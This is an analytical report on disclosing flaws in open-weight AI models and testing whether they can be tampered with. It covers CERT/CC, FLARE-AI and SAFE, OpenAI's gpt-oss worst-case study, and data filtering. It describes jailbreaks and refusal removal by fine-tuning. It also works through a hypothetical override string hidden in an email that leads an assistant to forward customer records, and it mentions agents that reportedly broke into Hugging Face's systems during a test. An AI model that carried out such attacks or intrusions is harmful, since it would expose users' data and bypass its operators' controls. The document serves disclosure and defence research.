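*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that the concept of a vulnerability is too narrow for models. It notes that a 2019 CVE covers a weakness in Proofpoint's email protection that let outsiders build a copycat model, whereas a method of evading Cylance's malware detector got a notice from the response centre CERT but no CVE. Biased or harmful output may not fit the definition at all.

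They propose to record flaws, which they define as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The developer would publish a detailed model card. In its statement of intent, the developer might promise images that are safe for children, or a malware detector with a false-positive rate of 0.001. The scope would exclude known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year.

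A person reporting a flaw would submit inputs, the resulting outputs and an argument that the outputs violate the card. The developer would first check that the evidence supports the claim, then decide whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If the developer rejected the report, the submitter could appeal to an independent panel. This departs from CVE's practice of letting suppliers decide first. Cattell and colleagues want the panel partly because the developer may be the only party able to verify the problem, though this reason is weaker for open-weight models.

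Their standard of evidence is statistical, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. One spam message in an inbox shows little about a spam filter, but a reliable way to get past it is worth reporting. Some failures, though, are so serious that a single instance should count.

The proposal was tried at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants filed 200 reports on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers deliberately put unachievable claims in OLMo's documentation so that participants would have plenty to contradict. They paid $7,400 in rewards. OLMo's own safety staff and their collaborators judged the reports, so the event was a better test of the standard than of an independent panel.

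Most rejected reports failed at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that they gave one example of a known kind of failure and didn't show a systematic flaw. The judges introduced $50 rewards for interesting single prompts and $500 rewards for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks to collect the smaller reward, so the judges stopped paying it for jailbreaks at the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated at first but then gathered broader evidence and earned $2,350 in total.

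It was also hard to tell which component was at fault. OLMo ran with a separate filter, WildGuard, and the organisers found that the way they had connected the two was more permissive than they expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than blocking the answer. Many reports therefore reflected this set-up. An open-weight registry would face the same problem whenever a tester added a filter that other users don't run.

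### A model with no stated intent

McGregor and colleagues conclude that nobody can show that a model violates a design intent its developer never stated. Suppose a developer releases weights with a licence, some benchmark scores and no account of what the model is for. A tester finds that the model gives working instructions for an attack on a hospital network. Under the 2024 definition, this finding isn't a flaw because the behaviour doesn't contradict any stated intent.

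Cattell and colleagues call Mistral's model card "quite sparse" and say that releasing a base model, meant for others to build on, essentially excludes many reportable flaws. A developer could therefore reduce its count of flaws by promising less. OLMo's ambitious documentation, by contrast, led to 200 reports. Even more strangely, if someone removes a model's refusals and publishes an "uncensored" copy, stating that it never refuses, the copy has a flaw when it declines to help with an attack.

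The proposal partly addresses this with its "common use" clause, which would bring a use within scope once enough people used a general-purpose model that way, even if the developer had never mentioned it. The panel could also recommend publishing an out-of-scope problem because of its potential impact. But download counts don't show what people do with a model on their own machines, and knowing that many people use it for programming doesn't settle whether it should write exploits. The panel would have to set that standard itself, and would then judge the model by the panel's policy rather than the developer's intent.

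### Recording evaluations instead of defects

CVE still seems the right place for faulty loading software and, in some cases, for poisoned weights. A model registry could link to those CVE records. For jailbreaks and dangerous abilities, it could borrow CVE's permanent identifiers, its requirement to name an affected product, and its practice of keeping a disputed record visible with an explanation. It could also assign identifiers in unclear cases, as CVE does, so that people can discuss an issue before they agree on what it is.

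The yes-or-no decision that a defect exists is much harder to carry over to AI models. An evaluation report can avoid that decision by stating that a named tester ran certain prompts on a certain file and got harmful answers in, say, 37 of 100 attempts. This statement is true or false whatever the developer intended, even if the developer never claimed the model would refuse. The report can also record a good result, whereas a CVE record must name at least one product that is or might be affected.

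CVE's counting rules also fit unsafe model behaviour poorly. CNAs are supposed to give separate identifiers to vulnerabilities that a supplier can fix independently of each other. But a developer who retrains a model to resist one jailbreak may change its response to hundreds of others. It's unclear how many separate faults those jailbreaks expose, which makes faults harder to count than test runs. The permanence of released weights is no obstacle, because CNAs should assign an identifier even if no fix exists.

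Severity scores can go out of date, which is another reason to keep the original measurements. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026, scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, but would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw. A registry that kept only the 2021 score would therefore be outdated, even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. The scale also has little to grade in a model that never refuses, because it scores techniques for bypassing safeguards.

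Ten auditors who test the same jailbreak will produce ten evaluation reports, and someone has to work out that they concern one problem. A registry might therefore still need flaw identifiers to group related reports, including single findings from a system like the one in *FLARE-AI* (2026). Reports also still require judgement, because a tester who counts "harmful answers" has to decide what is harmful. But if the report includes the prompts and the scoring rule, a reader who disagrees can apply a different rule to the same answers.

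## Reporting flaws found after release

Someone who finds a flaw in a released model has to decide whom to tell and when to publish. The usual practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately, the supplier has a set time to prepare a fix, and the details then become public. Publishing immediately would give attackers a method that works against every user, but a supplier with no deadline might never fix the flaw.

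Finders who want help can go to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify a report and then decide whether to take the case. They may turn down a valid report because it is minor or they lack time. If they accept it, they contact the supplier and plan to publish after 45 days. They first share a draft with the supplier, the finder and companies further down the supply chain. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the deadline applies whether or not a patch exists, though active attacks or the need to change an established standard can move the date.

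### A deadline without a patch

This process can work well when the developer hosts the model. CERT/CC told OpenAI about a ChatGPT jailbreak in December 2024, and according to a note by Christopher Cullen, OpenAI mitigated it.

In a 2025 case, two people had each found a jailbreak that worked, with almost the same wording, on most of the well-known AI assistants. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) shows that five developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, received notice on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. CERT/CC published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. The note includes a reply only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC named DeepSeek's service among those affected by the first jailbreak, but its table of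 suppliers lists the company as "Not Affected".

According to the note, various providers changed their services to block the jailbreak. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral also publish model weights, and those changes couldn't affect downloaded copies.

Privately notifying the developer still works for open-weight models, and verifying a flaw is easier because the file doesn't change. The 45-day deadline is more difficult to apply. It is meant to give the supplier time to protect users before attackers learn the method. A model's developer can use that time to train a better version, but most people running the old one will first hear of the flaw when it becomes public.

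### The 2025 proposal

In March 2025, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by 34 authors, proposed a disclosure system for AI flaws. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, explain that many researchers either reported nothing or told only one developer, even when the same flaw affected other companies' models.

One proposal is for finders to use a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it violates, and includes tags to help recipients set priorities. For harmful outputs, finders would also state how often these appear in response to relevant prompts.

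They also wanted legal protection for researchers acting in good faith. Developers' terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection, and reading them broadly can deter testing. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the agreed rules of engagement. An auditor who runs downloaded weights on a private machine probably needs this protection less, although a model's licence can also impose restrictions. The protection matters more when the auditor wants to test the developer's hosted models for a flaw found in the open one.

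The third element was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to developers, data providers, model hubs, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. For open-weight models, the broad list of recipients is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because hubs and hosts can act on copies that the developer doesn't control.

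### FLARE-AI, from form to recipient

Some of the same authors later built FLARE-AI, which covers the standard report and part of the routing. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. *FLARE-AI*, the paper on the project, found that only 3 allowed anonymous reports, while 8 coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields, on a page that OpenAI runs through the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, to 53 on MITRE's AI incident form. Only two forms recorded whether the finder had already gone public or planned to, although recipients said this information was critical for deciding what to handle first.

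Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, with later questions depending on earlier answers. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found. Among other changes, the team relabelled "policy violations" as "potential policy violations", because the original wording seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing. The developers consulted were all North American companies, so the team did not hear from the Chinese firms that make most of the capable open-weight models.

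Filing a report takes eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the website rejects the report and refers the reporter to the appropriate authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine whether a report is classified as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would presumably be a vulnerability.

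The reporter then identifies the system and can leave contact details. In later steps, the reporter enters the likely impact, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, evidence, and any plans to publish. The website uses the selected product to suggest policies that the behaviour may violate.

FLARE-AI turns these answers into a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so other software can interpret it. The paper's sample report describes a way to extract part of the weights of OpenAI models through the company's interface. It lists the flaw's severity as high and its prevalence as uncommon, and includes the reporter's plan to disclose the flaw within 30 days.

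In the last step, the website proposes recipients based on the affected product and the type of flaw. The reporter chooses among them or downloads the file and sends it themselves. According to Zhu and colleagues, at the July launch the website could send reports directly only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other recipients, it only produced a list and a file to download.

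One working route appears to lead to CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes a connection between FLARE-AI and VINCE, CERT/CC's case-management platform. CERT/CC's experts can review a FLARE-AI report, contact the affected suppliers, publish a vulnerability note and issue a CVE identifier. As the last section explained, many jailbreaks would probably not qualify for an identifier, but the 2025 case shows that CERT/CC will sometimes coordinate them anyway.

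FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. This leaves the finder in control and avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal, but it also means a report becomes a public record only if a recipient publishes it. The paper doesn't cover flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which it leaves to future work, so a report about a base model won't automatically reach the makers of its derivatives. The sample report identifies the affected model by name and version but not by file hash.

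Easier reporting could also worsen the flood of AI-generated reports, since one worthless report could waste time at dozens of organisations. Some open-source maintainers have already stopped accepting such reports, according to *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026). Researchers whom the FLARE-AI team consulted suggested detecting near-duplicates by their meaning, which would help with repeated reports but not with invented flaws. The FLARE-AI paper gives no results yet on whether the system increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

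### Databases of flaws and incidents

Several databases could keep the lasting record that FLARE-AI doesn't. The AI Incident Database collects incidents that have appeared in the news. Its *hugging face* page, for example, includes the July 2026 case in which OpenAI models reportedly broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also accepts weaknesses that haven't yet caused harm. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a rebuild that focuses on failures of general-purpose AI. The OECD has a common framework for reporting incidents, which some governments use to share information internally.

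Congress may add another flaw database. Three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June. Under the House Science Committee's substitute text, NIST could adapt an existing database instead of building one, and a university or research institution could run it. NIST would also have to help develop norms for when to make a flaw public. The bill itself doesn't specify when to do so, which is probably the hardest question for open-weight models.

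### Jailbreaks and confidentiality agreements

People who find jailbreaks often have nowhere suitable to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for such reports. To report a jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the finder must be admitted to a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, including a request for chemical weapon instructions, and got only an automated reply.

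Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that liability is part of the reason, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue for negligence. Both have a stake in this, as Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But they quote the confidentiality terms directly, and the terms are as broad as they claim. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 shows that a company can do without such terms. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

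They ask developers to do four things now:

- Limit confidentiality agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and can tell governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for grading a jailbreak's severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Accept reports all year, across many kinds of harm.
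- Regularly share jailbreak data and defences with other developers.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports by a common standard and notify every affected developer and relevant government bodies at the same time. Publication would come after a limited embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't set its length, but note that a few months was normal in software security. The clearinghouse would also pay finders from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish statistics such as how long it took to fix each model.

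The proposal assumes that the developer can change the model people are using. For downloaded weights, a clearinghouse could instead measure how soon the main hosting companies block a jailbreak, or how soon the developer releases a version that resists it. Notifying all affected developers at once would still help, since a jailbreak found in an open model may also work on closed models, which their developers can fix.

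### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Another proposal starts with incidents rather than flaws. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written with help from contributors at Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports so that the industry can learn from them.

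According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report cases in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. They would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts and records of the tools the agent used. An incident would still be reportable if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

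Under the draft, members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers of a credible exposure of their data. Members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days and publish a preliminary account within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. They would follow with an update on remedies within 90 days.

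SAFE's members would include companies that run models as well as those that develop them. This would suit open-weight models, because only the company running a downloaded model has the logs of what it did. But a criminal who runs a model has no reason to join, and a jailbreak that a researcher finds in a laboratory wouldn't normally count as an incident. A registry could cite only what members publish, since the first reports are confidential.

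Getting companies to participate may also be difficult. The draft offers no formal legal protection to a company that discloses damaging details, and OpenAI and Anthropic weren't members of the alliance when the draft appeared. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in September that the alliance had joined the foundation, but the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents SAFE as a request for comments.

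### One flaw in a base model with 3,000 derivatives

Suppose a developer publishes a base model called Heron, and Hugging Face lists 3,000 derivatives of it. A researcher finds a nonsense string that makes Heron follow whatever text comes next, even if Heron would normally refuse or the operator's instructions forbid it. The string works in 41 of 50 attempts on the original model and also works on 17 of the 20 most popular derivatives.

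An attacker running Heron could add this string to a request for malware. An outsider could hide it in an email to a company whose Heron-based assistant reads incoming messages, and then tell the assistant to forward customer records.

The researcher sends the prompts, results and file hashes to a coordinator, who reruns the test and has to decide whom to tell.

| Who is told | What they can do | What they can't do |
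|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer | Train and release a corrected version; warn known customers | Change or recall existing copies |
| Hugging Face | Put a warning on model pages; contact authors; stop distributing a file | Reach copies that people have already downloaded |
| Companies that host Heron for others | Block the string or replace the model for all their customers | Protect anyone who runs Heron elsewhere |
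| Makers of derivatives | Test their own versions and release replacements | Make their users switch |
| Companies running their own copies | Filter inputs; limit what the assistant may do without approval | Act before they hear of the flaw |

The coordinator can't keep the string secret among so many people. Telling the makers of 3,000 derivatives is close to publishing it, and anyone who can read a filter that blocks the string can see it. In software, someone is usually in charge of deciding who learns of a flaw first. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes an OpenAI plan for handling AI-discovered software flaws in which the maintainers decide. Nobody maintains all the copies of Heron, so the coordinator would have to choose. Starting with the developer, Hugging Face and the largest hosts would make sense, because a few organisations can protect many users. Makers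 of "uncensored" versions may not care that the string defeats refusals, but their users could still lose data to the email attack.

Publishing the string would do little to help someone who wants malware and already has the weights, because that person can remove the refusals altogether. The string is more useful against hosted copies, where users can't change the weights, but hosts could block it within days of a private warning.

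Whether to publish the email attack is a harder decision. Publication would show attackers exactly how to carry it out, and many small companies would be slow to respond. But those companies can't defend themselves against a flaw they have never heard of, and the developer can't warn them privately because it doesn't know who they are. Secrecy also protects them less over time, because anyone can search for similar strings on a private copy of Heron without the developer noticing.

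Publication would probably help defenders more than attackers here, provided it happened in stages. The coordinator could give the main hosts a week or two, then publish a warning that lists the affected files and advises companies to restrict what their assistants can do. It could publish the string itself at 45 days, so that people can test the remaining derivatives. Waiting longer would make sense only if someone was using the time to protect more copies.

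The answer would be different if the string's only use were to extract instructions for a chemical weapon. An ordinary company wouldn't need the string to protect itself, and publishing it would help attackers who lack the skill to alter weights. The coordinator could publish the names of the affected files and the success rate, and share the string only with developers, hosts and testers who could use it to check a defence.

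## Testing a model that anyone can modify

Most safety tests send prompts to a finished model and score its answers. This matches how people use a closed model fairly well, because customers can't access its weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can change it before using it, so the same test covers only users who run it unmodified.

Removing a model's safety training can take a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing, according to studies cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models. A model that passed its evaluation may therefore have derivatives that would have failed, and nobody has to test those before people use them. The attacker may not need to collect the examples, because people can get a safety-trained model to write them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management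 Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

In a tampering test, the tester modifies the weights, as a malicious user could, and then measures what the model will do. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) concluded from the published research that such attacks elicit harmful capabilities more effectively than prompts do.

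A good refusal score can be misleading when anyone can modify the model. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60% of a set of dangerous biology questions but refuses 95% of the time. It gives useful help on about 3% of them (60% × 5%). If someone cuts the refusal rate to 5% without making the answers less accurate, that share rises to 57% (60% × 95%). Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger.

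### The greatest harm within a budget

As Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, note, someone with enough computing power could train a dangerous model from scratch. A useful measure of risk therefore has to specify what the attacker can spend. Worst-case risk is the greatest harm reachable by any modification that costs at most a budget *B*:

$$R(B) = \max_{a:\ \mathrm{cost}(a)\,\le\,B} H(a(\theta))$$

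Here θ is the released weights, *a* is a modification, and *H* is the harm the modified model could do. The budget can include money, computing power, time and expertise. Leaving the weights unchanged is one of the options and uses none of the budget, so worst-case risk is never lower than the risk of the model as released. Worst-case risk also can't fall as the budget grows.

Nobody can measure *H* directly, so testers use a stand-in, such as the share of dangerous tasks that a model completes. Real harm also depends on defences outside the model, and Tse and colleagues want developers to consider these defences when deciding how much risk is acceptable. The same weights are less dangerous in a country where DNA synthesis companies must screen orders.

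Testing some of the possible modifications to a model gives a lower bound on its worst-case risk, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. Suppose a tester modifies a model in five ways, and the most dangerous of the five copies completes 12% of the tasks. The worst case is then at least 12%, but a sixth method might have produced a copy that completes 40%. If the developer had promised to keep the figure below 10%, this result would disprove the promise. It would be consistent with a promise of 20% but wouldn't establish it.

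Ordinary prompt tests give only a lower bound, as Tse and colleagues write. They also write that tampering tests give "tighter upper bounds", but this is true only if the tester's attack is at least as strong as any the adversary could carry out. Otherwise, a tampering test also gives a lower bound, though usually a higher and more informative one.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety. Zhang (2026) quotes him in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, alongside an admission by Anthropic from the same month. After extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model whose weights outsiders couldn't alter, the company couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state develop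 weapons of mass destruction.

### How much a clean result proves

Even with a single modified copy, the tester sees only a sample of its answers. Suppose a tester makes 30 independent attempts to get harmful help and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. An attacker who tried ten times at that rate would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

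An auditor needs 299 attempts without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty rewordings of one question reveal less than thirty different questions, because a model that refuses the first wording will probably refuse most of the others.

Testing several copies adds to the uncertainty. If a tester makes 20 modified copies and gets no harmful answers in 30 attempts on each, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that all 20 have harmful-answer rates below about 18%. More attempts would lower this limit, but they would provide no information about copies the tester never made.

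### Describing the attacker

A budget in dollars is still a vague description, because the same money goes much further for an experienced engineer than for a beginner. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of attacker:

- **Ordinary users** leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools.
- **Skilled developers** have a single computing node and use public tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
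- **Professional teams** can fine-tune a whole model and build software around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

These types overlap because ordinary users can download any modified model that someone better equipped has shared, such as one whose safeguards a professional team has removed. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately fine-tuned to lack safeguards. The largest models are a partial exception, since running them takes hardware and skills that most people lack.

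Zhang proposes a more detailed profile with six attributes: technical sophistication, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A lone biologist with six months and no laboratory would score very differently from a criminal group with its own servers. Evaluators would fill in the profile before testing, as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before seeing a trial's results. This would stop a developer from deciding, after a bad result, that the attacker was unrealistically strong.

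The profile also affects the choice of test. An automated question set involves no human attacker. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with or without the model's help, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. A trial with students provides little evidence of what a trained virologist could do.

### What developers test

Few developers thoroughly test modified copies of their models. Paskov and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and miss the risks that open release adds. They propose four criteria for making evaluations proportionate to those risks, and most of the 37 model families they reviewed met none of them. The review covered models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026, so the result isn't due to older models released before these risks were well known.

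Developers have no settled method for testing how models behave after malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such tests as necessary but uncommon, and notes that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. This limits what the results can show, but the tests are still worth running because even a crude attack can disprove a claim that safeguards are hard to remove.

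Casper and colleagues also consider tampering tests necessary, and list them among five areas where open-weight safety research has important gaps. They describe 16 open problems in all, several of which are harder to solve because of poor documentation. Model cards often omit how much training data the developer filtered out or how much computing power it used to do so. When filtering works for one model and fails for another, outsiders can't tell whether the idea or its execution was at fault.

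Open-weight models often lack tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning ones designed to survive changes to the weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 1 as having none. A tampering test of such a model will probably succeed quickly, but it can still be worth running because it shows what the model can do once it stops refusing.

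*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a checklist for better reporting. Developers would state whether they had confirmed by testing that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards and, if known, how much training it takes to weaken them. They would also report whether they had repeated their safety tests after steps such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The checklist would expose missing tests, but readers can learn little from a ticked box unless the developer also reports how hard the testers tried.

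Effort varies widely between evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* found that organisations assume different attackers, allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges, which makes their results hard to compare. It calls for testers to fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, one model can look safer than another just because its testers gave up sooner.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

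Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of the model it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The first step was to remove the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. The researchers rewarded the model only for being helpful, and it stopped refusing without losing any capability.

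The researchers then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while it practised. For cybersecurity, the model worked in a coding environment on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. During evaluation, the researchers also gave the model extra chances, for example by generating several answers and choosing the best.

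*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) compared the modified gpt-oss models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It reports that the modified models scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's internal evaluations, though sometimes by a small margin. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Zhang also says the study concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risk.

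OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check how it had tested whether malicious fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b up to the company's "High" capability thresholds for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One reviewer was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It reviewed OpenAI's own experiment, which gave less assurance than repeating the experiment independently would have.

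The study's great strength was that OpenAI's own researchers acted as the attackers. They knew the model better than anyone and had far more computing power than most criminals. If they couldn't reach a dangerous level, a skilled developer with a rented machine probably couldn't either, at least with the methods of the time. The result was still a lower bound on what the model could be modified to do, since other fine-tuning methods or better tools might have gone further.

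The comparison with o3 is less convincing because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and block misuse, but had no such control over downloaded copies of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. On that view, an open model isn't acceptable just because it is slightly less capable than an acceptable closed one.

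Comparing gpt-oss with other open models made more sense, because it addressed marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what attackers can already do. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, another may add little risk. But this argument can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend as well. A registry would therefore need to record both the model's own score and the gap between it and the scores of current competing models.

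Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Casper and colleagues had cited estimates of six to twelve months. The gpt-oss study is still a useful example of how to run a tampering test, but its reassuring findings about open-weight models in August 2025 don't extend to those of December 2026.

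### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal removal is so effective because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. A developer can try to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge by filtering the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows. The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues that filtered out text related to biological threats. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models pretrained on filtered text resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched after training. According to Casper, curating training data makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering.

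Casper and colleagues report that O'Brien's filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. However, it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when the developer can leave out most of a scientific field, and much less well against general tendencies such as writing abusive text. It is hard to apply to cybersecurity because defenders have little use for a model that knows nothing about attacking software.

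Whether filtering training data works also depends on how the developer does it. OpenAI's researchers tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. An auditor therefore can't give a model credit just because its developer reports filtering the data.

A filtered model can also use information it is given, so it may be able to reason about material it never learned if an attacker connects it to a search engine or pastes in a scientific paper. This may matter more as people use models as agents with web access. A tampering test should therefore include a version with search tools, as OpenAI's biology test did.

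Defences added after pretraining have been weaker. Some try to arrange the weights so that fine-tuning can't easily restore harmful behaviour, and others try to make the model forget a subject, which researchers call unlearning. In November 2025, Casper estimated that current techniques could resist a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at best, where each step is one small update to the weights. Tse and colleagues mention leading unlearning methods that attackers defeated by fine-tuning the model on only ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject.

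According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, filters released with a model can still prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users, even though anyone who has the weights can switch them off. The filters could support a safety claim about a company that keeps them on, but not about an attacker who has the weights.

### Removing a capability afterwards

Developers often find out that a model has a dangerous capability only after they have trained it. Retraining from scratch is expensive, so they would like to remove that capability and leave the rest of the model intact. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tested existing methods for doing this and reported in November 2026 that none of them succeeded.

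The experiments used harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, such as facts about geography and film directors, and the ability to program in Perl. The edited models had to lose the target knowledge, keep related skills, and resist both fine-tuning and abliteration. The definition of success extends the worst-case formula by taking the maximum over different ways of asking a question as well as over different attacks, and by measuring the model at the numerical precision people will actually use.

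Asking a question differently often recovered an answer that an edited model seemed to have lost. Two edited models refused all 159 geography questions when asked directly. When the researchers offered candidate answers and asked for a yes or no on each, the models chose the right one about 91% of the time if it was among the candidates, compared with 96% for an unedited model. This result is weaker than it looks because a smaller model had suggested the candidates, and its most frequent suggestion was right about as often across the whole set. The result was clearer for the models edited most deeply with another method, which did worse on one recall test but still picked the true answer every time in the yes-or-no format.

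Removing a skill in a controlled way was difficult. Editing every layer of an eight-billion-parameter model lowered its success rate on Perl problems slowly at first, then from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Many of these runs damaged the model's skill in Bash, another programming language, before removing enough of its skill in Perl. Editing a single layer did less damage, and all five of those runs reached their target cleanly. However, each edited model regained at least half of its lost ability after training on eight examples.

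A defence against one attack also failed to protect against another. The researchers trained three models to resist abliteration, and these still refused at least 89% of the test questions after abliteration, while models with ordinary refusal training refused none. But fine-tuning had broken the refusals of both groups by the researchers' first check, after eight training steps. Testing only abliteration would have made the defence seem much more effective than it was.

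Numerical precision can also make a tester wrongly conclude that an attack or a defence has failed. Developers often train a model with high-precision numbers and release it with lower-precision ones, and the rounding can erase small changes. In the gentlest attempt to restore Perl, 82% of the recovered ability vanished when the researchers tested the model at lower precision. After stronger attacks, the model kept almost all of the recovered ability, so rounding doesn't protect a model.

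Finally, Proud and Fram tried to find the weights or features that held a piece of knowledge and edit only those. None of the four methods they tested clearly beat less targeted editing.

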